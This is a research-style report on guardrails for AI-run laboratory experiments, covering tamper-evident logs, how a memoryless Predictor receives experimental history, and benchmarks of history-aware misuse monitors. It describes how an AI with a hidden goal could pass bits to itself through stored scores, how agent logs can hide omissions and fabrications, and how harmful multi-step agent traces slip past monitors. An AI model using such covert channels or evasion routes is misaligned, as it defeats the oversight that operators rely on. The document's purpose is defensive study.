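A guardrail also needs a way to detect later changes to the record. In a tamper-evident log, each new entry includes a hash of the previous one, which is a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If somebody changes the leftover amount in entry 14 from 4 g to zero, the entry's new hash won't match the one stored in entry 15.

An append-only log, to which the software can add entries but not edit them, is weaker than a hash chain because someone with administrator access to the database could still change or delete a row without detection (Buta, *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*). Part 11 does not explicitly require a hash chain. Hash chains are rare in AI agents, since *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

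If somebody deletes the last five entries of a hash chain, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) states that a verifier needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source to detect this. Without these, anyone who controls the whole log could also rewrite it from any point and recalculate the later hashes undetected.

Old records are also a difficulty when, for example, a laboratory with ten years of notebooks starts using a guardrail. Buta advises against adding hashes to old entries, because whoever adds them could generate valid hashes for any content. Documenting when the hash chain began is more honest.

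Even an intact chain doesn't show that the entries are true or complete. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for public logs of signed statements, explains that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it, and that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

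*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a laboratory writes all its own records, its logs can be identical, with valid hashes and signatures, whether it never ran step C or ran it and left it out. No rule based only on those logs can reliably confirm that step C never happened. In an experiment Zhao reports, a hash chain over an AI agent's log detected none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, whereas a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28.

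The experimenter's record should be checked against a second record that the experimenter doesn't write. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents, and in all of them the software that drives the agent was the only writer of the record. When AI models and a panel of people read such records, even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations. In a laboratory, the second record could be a supplier's list of deliveries or the log of an instrument that another department runs. The records should be compared in both directions, because a delivery with no matching entry suggests an omission and an entry with no matching delivery suggests an invention. The comparison can't check events that the second record doesn't cover, such as steps the experimenter carries out elsewhere.

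### An unrecorded leftover

Suppose that the leftover row is missing from the sample record. Step B made 10 g of product and the laboratory used 6 g, but there is no entry for the other 4 g. The laboratory now proposes step C, which can cause harm only if a usable amount of the product still exists. As in the earlier calculation, the relevant theory has a probability of 60% and a harmful purpose has a probability of 6%, so the estimated harm is

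P(usable product) × 0.60 × [0.90 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.94] ≈ P(usable product) × 3.8%.

If the scaffold treats the blank field as "nothing left", the estimate is zero and the guardrail allows step C. Zhao considers a similar case, in which an entry is missing from an email agent's log, and calls the verdict undecidable because something absent from the record may still exist. A guardrail that needs a number can calculate one from how often people leave this field blank.

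Suppose 70% of comparable runs leave a usable amount. Laboratories leave the field blank after 20% of those runs, and after 50% of the runs with nothing left, because many people skip a field when they have nothing to enter. Then

P(usable product | blank) = (0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.50) ≈ 0.48,

and the estimated harm is 1.8%. With a step threshold of 1 percentage point, and practically no risk without step C, the guardrail blocks it.

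The answer depends on why the entry is missing:

| Reading of the blank | Probability of a usable leftover | Estimated harm of step C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing is left | 0% | 0% |
| People skip the field more often when nothing is left | 48% | 1.8% |
| A storage failure lost the entry | 70% | 2.7% |
| People with a harmful purpose also hide leftovers | 52% | 6.0% |

The last row assumes that experimenters with a harmful purpose leave the field blank after 80% of the runs with a usable leftover. A blank is then also evidence about purpose, and raises the probability of a harmful purpose from 6% to 14%. This makes the estimate higher than the 3.8% for a laboratory that had recorded a usable leftover. It would be very hard to find out how often people really hide leftovers, so a guardrail should not rely heavily on this row.

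When a field is blank, the scaffold has to show the Predictor that the field exists and has no entry. Zhang and colleagues' system explicitly marks missing and outdated measurements, and a laboratory log could similarly distinguish "none left", "not measured" and "entry lost".

Other entries can make the gap matter less. Given the quantities made and used, at most 4 g is left, so if step C needed 5 g, the guardrail could ignore the blank. If 4 g is enough, it would be sensible for the scaffold to pause step C and request a weighing before refusing it. About half of the laboratories in the second row of the table would turn out to have nothing usable left. An empty container would lower the estimate, but not to zero, because the product could be in a different container.

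## Fitting a long experimental history into a model's input

A record helps the guardrail only if it is included in the Predictor's current query. When Bengio launched LawZero, he described the AI he wanted as "memoryless and state-less". The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines a Predictor as a model whose output depends only on the current query and which cannot store information in one query for use in another. Queries also have a maximum length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

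The scaffold therefore has to write the history into every query. The paper expects a query's context to be a long list of statements joined by "and", some of which may contain alternatives joined by "or". A laboratory's record fits this form quite well. For example, one statement could be "balance 3 returned 4.0 g for container 22", and another could be "container 22 is in the store or somebody has emptied it".

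### Why the Predictor has no memory

The designers left out memory for safety reasons. Bengio and colleagues (2025) explain that an agent typically has a persistent internal state, which holds its goals and its picture of its own situation. This state changes as observations arrive, and it could hide goals that nobody intended. Without it, every query goes to a fresh instance, and the same query always gets the same answer.

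Having no memory also makes it harder for a Predictor's errors to be coordinated across queries. The July 2026 paper argues that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many queries in a coordinated way. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to make 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users before serious harm results. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of Predictors would make all 10,000. The safety theorem doesn't assume independence, so this calculation only illustrates the scale.

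An external record may bring back what the designers of Scientist AI removed. The 2025 paper says somebody could turn the system into an agent by feeding its own outputs and new observations back into the next query. The designers want to avoid this, at least when they use the system in a purely non-agentic way. A guardrail that reads an experimenter's history does at least half of this, because the history adds new observations to the next query.

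The new observations seem less worrying than the Predictor's own outputs. Instruments and people produce the observations, and the Predictor influences them only through which experiments the guardrail allows. But a Predictor with a hidden goal could use its outputs to pass information to itself in later queries. A score stored to 20 binary digits can carry up to 20 bits into the next query, so 500 scores could carry up to 10,000 bits, about as much as a page of text. A verdict of "allowed" or "refused" carries one bit, or 500 bits for the whole program.

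This is a reason to treat the scores differently from the rest of the record. The scaffold needs old scores for its running budget, and auditors need them too, but the Predictor does not. The optional history in the July 2026 paper includes past queries but not their answers.

The 2025 paper suggests two further safeguards. The scaffold can omit any reference to the AI from the query, for instance by writing "the proposal did not go ahead" instead of "the guardrail refused the proposal". If that isn't possible, the query can stipulate that the AI is disconnected from the world it is predicting.

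With these precautions, the Predictor learns about the laboratory's past from the record and has no private memory. People can read and correct the record, and the Predictor doesn't choose what goes into it. That last protection is weaker if a model writes the summaries included in later queries.

### How many tokens a history takes

An entry of 2,000 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, has room for an experiment's proposal, the protocol as run, the main readings and the leftover materials. At that length, a history of 500 experiments takes a million tokens. This would fill the million-token context window that Google first offered in 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and leave no room for the new proposal.

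Some published campaigns are much shorter, such as the nine runs in the log from *La Agente Óptima*. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models choose 30 to 100 experiments per campaign and took the outcomes from tables of known results instead of a laboratory. The microscopy archive that Kalinin and colleagues studied is far larger.

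The guardrail also has to reread the history at every proposal. If it reads all earlier entries before each of n experiments, it reads 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens in total, so doubling the program's length roughly quadruples the reading.

| Record | Entries | Tokens in the full record | Tokens read over the whole series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log in *La Agente Óptima* | 9 | 18,000 | 72,000 |
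| Longest campaigns of Akke and colleagues | 100 | 200,000 | 9.9 million |
| Hypothetical program | 500 | 1 million | 250 million |
| Microscopy archive | 118,298 | 237 million | 14 trillion |

The last row exaggerates the problem by treating the archive as one experimenter's work, but it shows that a guardrail for a busy shared facility can't simply read everything.

At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, monitoring the hypothetical program costs $500, or at most $2 per proposal. The step rule needs two probabilities, which could double the cost. For many laboratories, this would still be small compared with the cost of the experiments. The cost of monitoring matters more for software agents, which can act every few seconds. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its test runs used 0.5 to 1.5 million tokens, and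 that about 95% of these were input because each step repeated the full history.

Caching can avoid much of the repetition by storing the model's intermediate calculations for the unchanged part of the input, so the system processes only the new entries. This works best if the scaffold adds entries only at the end. Caching is compatible with statelessness because the answer still depends only on the query's text.

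### Four ways to supply the history

Suppose a laboratory has run 500 experiments and proposes another. The scaffold could give the Predictor any of the following:

| Method | Contents of the query, besides the proposal | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full record | All 500 entries | 1,000,000 |
| Retrieval | The 20 entries most closely related to the proposal | 40,000 |
| Layered summaries | The last 10 entries in full, 9 summaries of 10 experiments each, and 4 summaries of 100 each | 26,500 |
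| Running state | One table of current stocks, findings and probabilities | 5,000 |

The figures assume 500 tokens for each summary and 5,000 for the table. Every method except the full record sends some shortened version m of the history h, and the resulting score is

P(H | a, m) = Σ P(h | a, m) × P(H | a, h),

where the sum runs over all histories that the scaffold would have shortened to the same m. This is the same kind of averaging that made the single-proposal score too low for the one dangerous experimenter in 10,000, though over a smaller group. Shortening is harmless only if all the histories behind m would have received the same score.

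### The full record

The scaffold sorts each entry into observations and claims, arranges the entries chronologically, adds the proposal and sends everything to the Predictor. Nothing is lost in the process, but the Predictor may still use the entries badly.

Some entries in a long record will contradict each other, a problem that short records mostly avoid. A conditional probability is a ratio with the probability of the context in the denominator. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that an impossible context makes the denominator zero, and then every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. They worry that a hidden goal could exploit this freedom. If the scaffold states as facts that container 22 held 4 g and that it was empty at the same moment, the Predictor could return any probability of harm.

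Keeping observations separate from claims prevents most such cases. "The experimenter wrote 4 g" and "the balance returned 0.0 g" can both be true, and together they are evidence of a mistake or a false entry. The more often a scaffold rewrites claims as facts to save space, the more it risks creating contradictions that the original record didn't contain.

### Retrieval of related entries

A typical retrieval system turns the proposal and each entry into a list of numbers that represents its content, then picks the entries whose numbers are most similar to the proposal's. The scaffold puts only these entries into the query.

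An entry can be important without resembling the proposal. Step C may share little vocabulary with step A, even though C is dangerous only because of what A produced. For materials, following sample identifiers is safer than searching for similar entries. If the proposal for step C names container 22, the record leads from that container to the run of step B that filled it, and then to the run of step A that supplied B. This method doesn't find know-how, because know-how has no sample identifier.

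Retrieval also loses the overall pattern. The six experiments discussed earlier together put the probability of a harmful purpose at 61%. If the scaffold retrieves only two of them, the Predictor estimates that probability at 0.25%.

Searching specifically for signs of danger creates the opposite error. In the earlier example with two worrying readings and one clean one, this search would leave out the clean reading and raise the probability of the hazard theory from 52% to 67%. The query should therefore state how many entries exist and how the scaffold selected the ones included, so that the Predictor can allow for the selection.

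The July 2026 paper permits such lookups only if they make the answer to the current query more accurate, the retrieved text goes through the same sorting into observations and claims, and the process follows explicit criteria that people can audit. If a trained model chooses what to look up, its training should reward accuracy and never the answer's effects on the world. Otherwise the retrieval model could acquire the goals that the designers kept out of the Predictor.

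### Layered summaries

Here a model summarizes each group of ten experiments in a short text, and later summarizes ten of those texts in one. This keeps recent work detailed while reducing old work to a very brief summary. In the table above, 100 old experiments shrink from 200,000 tokens to 500.

Summaries can improve a monitor's judgement by removing irrelevant material. Tian and colleagues found that hierarchical summarisation improved their monitors' performance by up to 13%. But whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters before knowing what the laboratory will propose next.

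Suppose the entry for step A mentions a trace of a by-product that occurs in 1 in 100 runs. The by-product does not affect step B, so the summary leaves it out and reads, accurately, "Step A gave a usable product, and step B showed that it is stable." A year later, the laboratory proposes step C, which concentrates the by-product. Step C has a 20% probability of leading to harm if the by-product is present and a 0.1% probability if it is absent.

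A Predictor that reads the original entry returns 20%. From the summary, it can only use the general frequency of the by-product:

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

The step threshold is 1 percentage point and there is practically no risk without step C, so the guardrail blocks step C if it is given the record and allows it if it is given the summary. The 0.3% is well calibrated as an average over all laboratories with the same summary, but it is slightly too high for 99 out of 100 of them and too low for the other one.

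One remedy is to write a new summary for every proposal. The scaffold could divide the 500 entries into ten parts of 100,000 tokens, ask a model what in each part is relevant to step C, and send only the answers to the Predictor. This requires as much reading as the full record, but no single input is very long. It would catch the by-product if the model reading that part has the information that step C concentrates such substances. It could still miss a danger that depends on two entries in different parts if neither entry looks relevant alone.

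A remedy that takes less compute is to have each line of a summary list the entries it came from, so that the scaffold can fetch the originals when a line turns out to matter. But this wouldn't have helped with the by-product, because nothing in the summary gave the scaffold a reason to fetch the original entry.

### A running state

The scaffold can track the current state instead of describing the past. After each experiment, it updates a table of the materials in stock, the probability of each theory and the log-odds of a harmful purpose, using only the previous table and the newest entry in the record. At 7,000 tokens per update, 500 experiments take 3.5 million tokens, about a seventieth of the number needed to reread the full record each time.

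In principle, a table of probabilities can replace the history without losing anything that affects the estimate of harm. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior from earlier evidence serves as the prior for later evidence, so a table with the full joint probability of the laboratory's state, its purpose and the true theory would be enough. Real tables fall short of this in at least two ways.

A summary of the history that stores separate probabilities instead of joint ones can misstate the danger of the next step. Suppose a measurement leaves two equally likely explanations. Either the product of step B still exists and the hazard theory is false, or the product has decayed and the theory is true. If step C is dangerous only when the product exists and the theory is true, then step C is safe under both explanations. But multiplying the entries in a table that lists "product exists: 50%" and "theory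 true: 50%" would suggest a 25% chance of danger. With other measurements, the same shortcut would hide a danger.

They also cover only theories someone has already thought of, so if a new hazard theory comes up after 400 experiments, the scaffold has to go back to the raw entries.

Safety also depends on what maintains the table. If the Predictor rewrites it in free text after each experiment, the table becomes the kind of persistent memory the designers excluded. If ordinary code maintains it and queries the Predictor only for likelihoods, as suggested earlier for inferring an experimenter's goal, the Predictor never reads its own earlier outputs.

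The full record of about 100 experiments takes 200,000 tokens, and there is little reason to shorten a record of that size or smaller. For longer programs, it would be sensible to combine a stock list maintained by code with retrieval by sample identifier, and to reread the whole record in parts when a proposal starts a new line of work.

### What a history in the prompt does to a model's choices

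A record that fits into the context window may still distort a model's judgement. The study by Akke and colleagues gives the closest evidence, although their models chose experiments and did not estimate harm. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on seven datasets from biochemistry and materials science. Before each batch of experiments, the prompt listed every earlier experiment and its result.

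The models chose new experiments very similar to the ones already listed, and an explicit instruction to explore didn't change this. With step-by-step reasoning, they stayed closer to their history than every statistical method in the comparison except one, which takes the best result so far and changes a single ingredient. Although 92% of their reasoning traces mentioned exploration, how strongly the traces expressed an intent to explore had no correlation with two measures of how much the models explored, and only a weak one with a third.

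To find out whether the history caused this, the researchers removed it from the prompt. The models could still learn from the data through a statistical tool, which estimated how good each untried experiment would be and how uncertain that estimate was. Without the history in the prompt, the models explored about as much as a standard statistical method designed to try uncertain options. With both the tool and the history, they got only about halfway to that level. The effect on results was mixed, and with seven datasets the researchers could not establish an overall difference.

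These histories had at most 100 short entries, so the problem appeared long before they filled the models' input. A guardrail needs to consider hazards that no entry mentions, such as a dangerous by-product that nobody has looked for. If the same tendency affects harm estimates, a model given a long record may concentrate on variations of what the record already contains. The experiment also supports doing the calculations in separate software, as in the running state. Akke and colleagues note that many recent successful systems separate the two sources of information, either by turning the language model's background knowledge into a score for a statistical model or by turning the numerical data into text.

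The order of the entries can also affect the estimate of harm. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which the arrangement of examples in a prompt changed a model's answers. A guardrail's operators can check for this by reordering the entries. If every entry is dated, reordering removes no information, so the estimate should stay the same. If the estimate drops from 5.2% to 1% when the reading from step A is moved from the beginning of the prompt to the middle, the model is not using the record reliably.

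### The martingale test

A guardrail's estimates are hard to check against outcomes, because serious harm is rare and the guardrail exists to prevent it. One test that needs no outcomes is whether the estimates change as a Bayesian's would. New evidence can change a Bayesian's estimate a great deal, but the average of the possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the present estimate. Someone who expects their estimate of harm to rise should therefore raise it now. A quantity that behaves this way is called a martingale.

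Step B provides an example. Before step A produces its reading, the estimated harm of step B is 0.70%. The chance of a worrying reading is 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.9%, and it would raise the estimate to 5.17%. A clean reading has a chance of 94.1% and would lower it to 0.42%. The average is

0.059 × 5.17% + 0.941 × 0.42% ≈ 0.70%.

Suppose a model gives every reading double weight in log-odds. Its estimate would rise to 20% after a worrying reading and fall to 0.27% after a clean one, for an average of 1.4%. That is twice its present estimate, so the model fails the test.

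*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied this idea to language models. Its example is a clinical trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have finished. A model is given the 50 results and predicts the next one. It then generates results for further patients, adds them to its input and predicts again. The generated results add no new information, so the average prediction over many repetitions should not change. In simple synthetic tasks, it did change for Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in certain settings. The models could pass the test when the series of generated results was short, but their predictions drifted when it was longer.

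That version of the test requires data whose order doesn't matter, which excludes most laboratory records. The version for step B has no such requirement, because it tracks the probability of one fixed event as evidence arrives. The finding still matters for guardrails because it shows that a model's own outputs can shift its later estimates when nothing new has happened. This is another reason to leave old scores out of the query.

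A follow-up, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found a milder version of the problem. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while reading its previous answers. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift, and additional training also reduced it. The researchers note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for passing the test.

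### Entrenchment and overreaction

There are two opposite ways to fail. With entrenchment, high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, whatever the evidence. With overreaction, estimates swing too far and tend to come back. To tell them apart, He and colleagues fit a straight line to many cases:

change in estimate = β₀ + β₁ × present estimate.

For a Bayesian, β₁ is zero. A positive value indicates entrenchment and a negative value indicates overreaction. With a β₁ of 0.1, cases that start at 80% have an average change 5 percentage points higher than cases that start at 30%.

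They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A separate model read each reasoning trace and judged the confidence expressed at every step. β₁ was positive in 51 of 54 settings with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for contested opinions. Forecasts were also less accurate in settings with larger violations. Telling the models to think critically reduced the average only from 0.075 to 0.072. But the study measured how estimates changed while a model reasoned, not how they changed in response to new outside evidence.

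Akke and colleagues tested how models respond to new evidence. All five models overreacted to it, on every dataset they could analyse this way and with every type of prompt. The first batch of results moved the estimates about three times as much as later batches did. The models apparently stopped using most of their background knowledge as soon as they had some data, which agrees with Kawada and Kellis's finding that models give their own initial answers too little weight.

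They also corrected an error in the test itself. Suppose that a model updates perfectly, but that the judge reading its traces makes independent random errors. If the judge overestimates the first estimate, the next one will probably look lower, and the model will seem to have overreacted. When the true estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the judge's errors one of 0.1, a perfect Bayesian gets a β₁ of

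−0.1² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = −0.2.

The overreaction remained after the correction. Such errors lower β₁, so they can't explain the positive values that He and colleagues found.

The two results are compatible if models become more fixed in their beliefs when they reason without new information and overreact when data arrive. A guardrail could make both errors, because it may reason for a long time about one proposal and it gets new results with each experiment. An overreacting guardrail would block too much after a worrying result and, more dangerously, allow too much after a reassuring one.

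### Testing a guardrail on stored records

The operators of a guardrail could run the test on old records. They would cut each record off at some point, ask for an estimate, add the next entry and ask again. Among records with a first estimate of 5%, the second estimates should average about 5%.

The question has to stay the same throughout, because the harm from step B and the harm from step C are different quantities, and a rise from one to the other isn't an inconsistency. It would be easiest to ask about something the guardrail's decisions don't affect, such as whether the hazard theory is true. The sample must also include laboratories that stopped after a worrying result, since leaving them out would distort the average.

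A model that returns 0.7% whatever the record contains would pass the test, because β₁ would be exactly zero, but it would be useless. GPT-4o came close to this behavior in the goal-recognition test described earlier. The operators should therefore also change one important entry, for example by replacing a clean reading from step A with a worrying one, and check that the estimate for step B rises from about 0.4% to about 5%.

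## Tests of monitors that see history against monitors that do not

The most direct way to measure how much a history helps is to have one model judge the same actions with and without it. Scientist AI's Predictor does not exist yet, but three studies from 2026 made roughly this comparison using monitors, which are language models that read an AI agent's work and flag it if it looks harmful. Two studies used software agents and the third used agents that plan research and call scientific tools, but none involved physical experiments.

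### One message or the full record

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors on traces, which are transcripts of an agent carrying out a user's requests. Its main set has 1,165 traces, 582 of them harmful. In a harmful trace, the user makes a series of requests, typically seven, that each look harmless but together achieve a harmful goal. A second set has the same 582 goals with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. The figures below are for the harmful traces from both sets, tested against 525 harmless ones.

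Each monitor rated suspicion from 1 to 10 as the trace went on, and raised an alarm once the rating reached a threshold. Pramod and colleagues capped the false-positive rate at 10%, counting a harmless trace as a false positive if it had an alarm at any point. Within that cap, a monitor that read only the agent's current message raised an alarm on 78.4% of the harmful traces (its recall). A monitor that read the full record so far had a recall of 95.6%, so it missed about a fifth as many.

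On the main set alone, recall rose for all nine models that ran both versions. Mistral Small 3.2 gained 60 percentage points over its 35.0% recall from single messages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gained 7 points over its 90.0%.

A false-positive rate of 10% is far too high when harm is rare. If one trace in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor with the full record would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful trace. Pramod and colleagues also tried capping the rate at 2%. With that cap, five of the six main tests on Google's Gemma 4, the model they used most, had no usable threshold because too many harmless traces had the highest ratings.

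### Alarms inside the harm window

Recall counts an alarm at any point in a trace, even at the first message or after the harm has occurred. Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a harm window in each harmful trace. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes with the action that carries out the overall goal. In one trace of 72 messages, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. The agent drafted a harmful document at message 14, but the window opens at message 25 because that is when the agent decides to use it. The median window is ten messages long.

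A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first alarm falls inside the window. These are the results with Gemma 4:

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Recall | First alarm in window | First alarm in window, threshold fixed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Full record so far | The tasks taken together | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
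| Full record so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Quotations from the record | The agent's suspiciousness | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

Giving the monitor the full record halved the share of well-timed alarms, almost entirely because alarms came too early. Asking it about the agent's current action in light of the same record raised the share to 43.3%. The best result came from using two model calls. The first copies at least five relevant quotations from the record, and the second rates suspicion using only those quotations and the original task.

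The figures in the fourth column are optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best timing on the same traces. For the last column, they set the threshold beforehand using 58 other harmless traces. Recall hardly changed, but the monitor that rated the current action in light of the history dropped to 21.4% on timing, below the monitor with no history. The ranking was the same on average over 500 other random choices of harmless traces. So history clearly improves recall, but it improves timing only with a threshold that is hard to set in advance.

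Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms and found good reasons for all but one. Eighteen were raised on preparation, such as drafting a document for later misuse. Two were raised on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have started earlier.

Whether a laboratory's guardrail should act on preparation depends on what it can still stop later. An alarm at step B would be premature if the guardrail would reliably stop step C, but sensible if the laboratory could run step C somewhere else.

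The timing measure also penalises a monitor for raising the alarm at the user's request, which is when a guardrail that judges proposed experiments should raise it. The monitor that rated the tasks together often did this, one message before the agent agreed to the request, and got no credit. If only alarms on the agent's own messages count, its share rises from 16.6% to 41.0%.

### Judging the action or judging the record

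Two more of Pramod and colleagues' tests suggest that a guardrail should judge the proposed action using the history as context, as P(H | a, h) does, rather than rate how suspicious the history looks.

In the first test, every trace contains a planted instruction, and the agent follows it only in the harmful traces. The monitor that rated the tasks together ranked a random harmful trace above a random harmless one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Given the same record, the monitor that rated the agent's current action did so 98.5% of the time.

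In the second, Pramod and colleagues cut 548 harmful traces at the first harmful commitment and had the agent refuse instead. The monitor that rated the tasks together raised an alarm on 95% of these traces and gave the refusal an average rating of 9.3 out of 10. The monitor that rated the current action gave the refusal a 1, though it had raised an alarm before the refusal on 47% of the traces. A single rating of overall suspicion for a laboratory would mix what its refused proposals suggest about its purpose with what it has actually made.

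Having the monitor reason step by step made little difference to its rankings. They got slightly worse with the model Qwen3.6, which used 38 to 113 times as many output tokens as it did without reasoning, and slightly better with Gemma 4, which used 49 to 80 times as many.

Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and tool outputs in these synthetic multi-step traces, and Claude Opus 5 marked where the harm windows open. A model from another company marked 40 of the traces again and chose exactly the same message in 27.

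### Looking up related records

A company with millions of users can't have a model reread everything before each request. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks up related records and only occasionally has a model read them together. It works as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads the new request and its conversation, and scores them for suspicion from 0 to 1.
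2. The system turns the same text into a list of numbers, as in ordinary retrieval, and compares it with the centre of each existing group of records. It adds the request to the nearest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
3. Each group keeps its suspicious records, without duplicates and sorted by score.
4. If the new request has a high score, or the highest scores in its group add up to enough, a second model call reads the request together with the most suspicious related records. It then allows or refuses the request.

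Suppose the system sends a request for review if the request scores at least 0.8, or if the three highest scores in its group add up to at least 1.5. Three related requests with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would trigger a review, although none of them would alone. Adding the scores counts related records as separate evidence, but the sum only triggers a review, so double counting usually just causes an extra model call. A more serious problem is that the reviewing model gets the most suspicious records and not the reassuring ones, which could lead it to overestimate the harm.

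Comparing a request with group centres takes much less computing than comparing it with every past record. For about 99% of traffic, the delay was close to that of the standard monitor.

Brown and colleagues mixed harmful campaigns, each spanning many conversations, into harmless conversations from coding and web agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused a request.

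| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With related records | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | About 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With related records | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With related records | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The paper also contrasts the recall of 85.0% with 68.3% for the standard monitor at 100 to 1, but gives no false-positive rate for the second figure. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because their recall is equal. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, the standard monitor would refuse about 2,450 of the harmless ones, and the monitor with related records about 1,170. The monitor with related records also detected harm earlier, at 25.4 harmful steps by the paper's measure, compared with 37.2 for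 the standard monitor at its recall of 68.3%.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The gaps in recall in the table don't show this, because the false-positive rates differ between the two levels of traffic. To catch around 85% of campaigns, their monitor refused roughly 3% of harmless conversations when there were 10 for each harmful one, and 4.3% when there were 100. The number of wrongly refused conversations per harmful one therefore rose from about 0.3 to 4.3. A likely reason is that more harmless conversations end up in the same groups as harmful ones. The base rate in the earlier examples, one harmful program in 10,000, would be a much harder test.

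Part of the gain came from connecting records across user accounts. A guardrail for one experimenter with one identity already has those records together, so its gain could be smaller. Cost would also matter less, because a laboratory submits few proposals and reading the full record costs at most a few dollars.

The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose as the earlier text grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 8,000, then levelled off. For a laboratory with a million-token record, finding the right entries may therefore be more useful than adding more.

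### Carrying warnings through a research project

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on SafeScientist, an earlier system in which AI agents propose a research idea, run experiments with software tools, write a paper and review it. SafeScientist has separate safety checks for these stages, so a warning about the idea doesn't reach the agent that runs the experiments. SciTrace adds a shared risk record and a verifier for tool calls.

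At each stage, a model reads the current work, all earlier warnings, and a few safety checks retrieved from earlier in the session by keyword matching. It assigns one of five levels, from "safe" to "block". The overall level is the highest assigned so far, and certain pairs of risks raise it one more step, so it can never fall. A laboratory's history-conditioned score should drop if it destroys a dangerous product, but this system would keep the old warning at full strength.

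The verifier checks each tool call before it runs, together with all earlier calls. A model answers three questions, and the system calculates

s = 0.4 × (request is harmful) + 0.4 × (series is dangerous) + r.

The first two answers count as 0 or 1, and r is 0, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on how safe the call looks on its own. The system allows calls that score below 0.4, steers calls that score from 0.4 to 0.5 towards a safer alternative, and blocks the rest. If steps A, B and C are dangerous only in combination and the request looks legitimate, step C scores 0.4. The system would then suggest a safer version of step C instead of blocking it.

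Swaminathan and colleagues used a benchmark with 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks on risky tool use, in six scientific fields. Across four models, SciTrace raised the share of safe tool calls by an average of 14.3 percentage points over SafeScientist. They also tested each part separately on the model Qwen2.5-72B:

| System | Safe tool calls | Rejected tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeScientist | 78.1% | 87.0% |
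| With the shared risk record | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| With the verifier | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| With both (SciTrace) | 92.5% | 93.0% |

The verifier accounts for most of the improvement in tool calls. The shared risk record did little for tool calls by itself, but together with the verifier it raised the share of rejected tasks by 6 points. Nobody tested the retrieved safety checks separately, so their contribution is unknown. Swaminathan and colleagues note that keyword matching can miss the same hazard described in different words.

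In 80 tasks, SafeScientist approved every tool call, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the whole series unsafe. SciTrace's verifier flagged at least one call in 63 of these tasks (78.8%). This is encouraging, but the comparison can only favour SciTrace because it includes only series that SafeScientist missed, and leaves out any that SafeScientist caught and SciTrace would have missed. The series were also short, averaging 3.5 calls with a maximum of seven.

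It isn't clear how much of SciTrace's gain comes from history. When Swaminathan and colleagues gave the question about the series no weight and increased the weight of the other two, the share of safe calls fell from 92.5% to 86.0%, still well above SafeScientist's 78.1%. So a little under half of the gain depended on the question about the series, and the rest may come from having another model check every call. Testing a verifier without the earlier calls in its input would have settled this, but the study did not do so.

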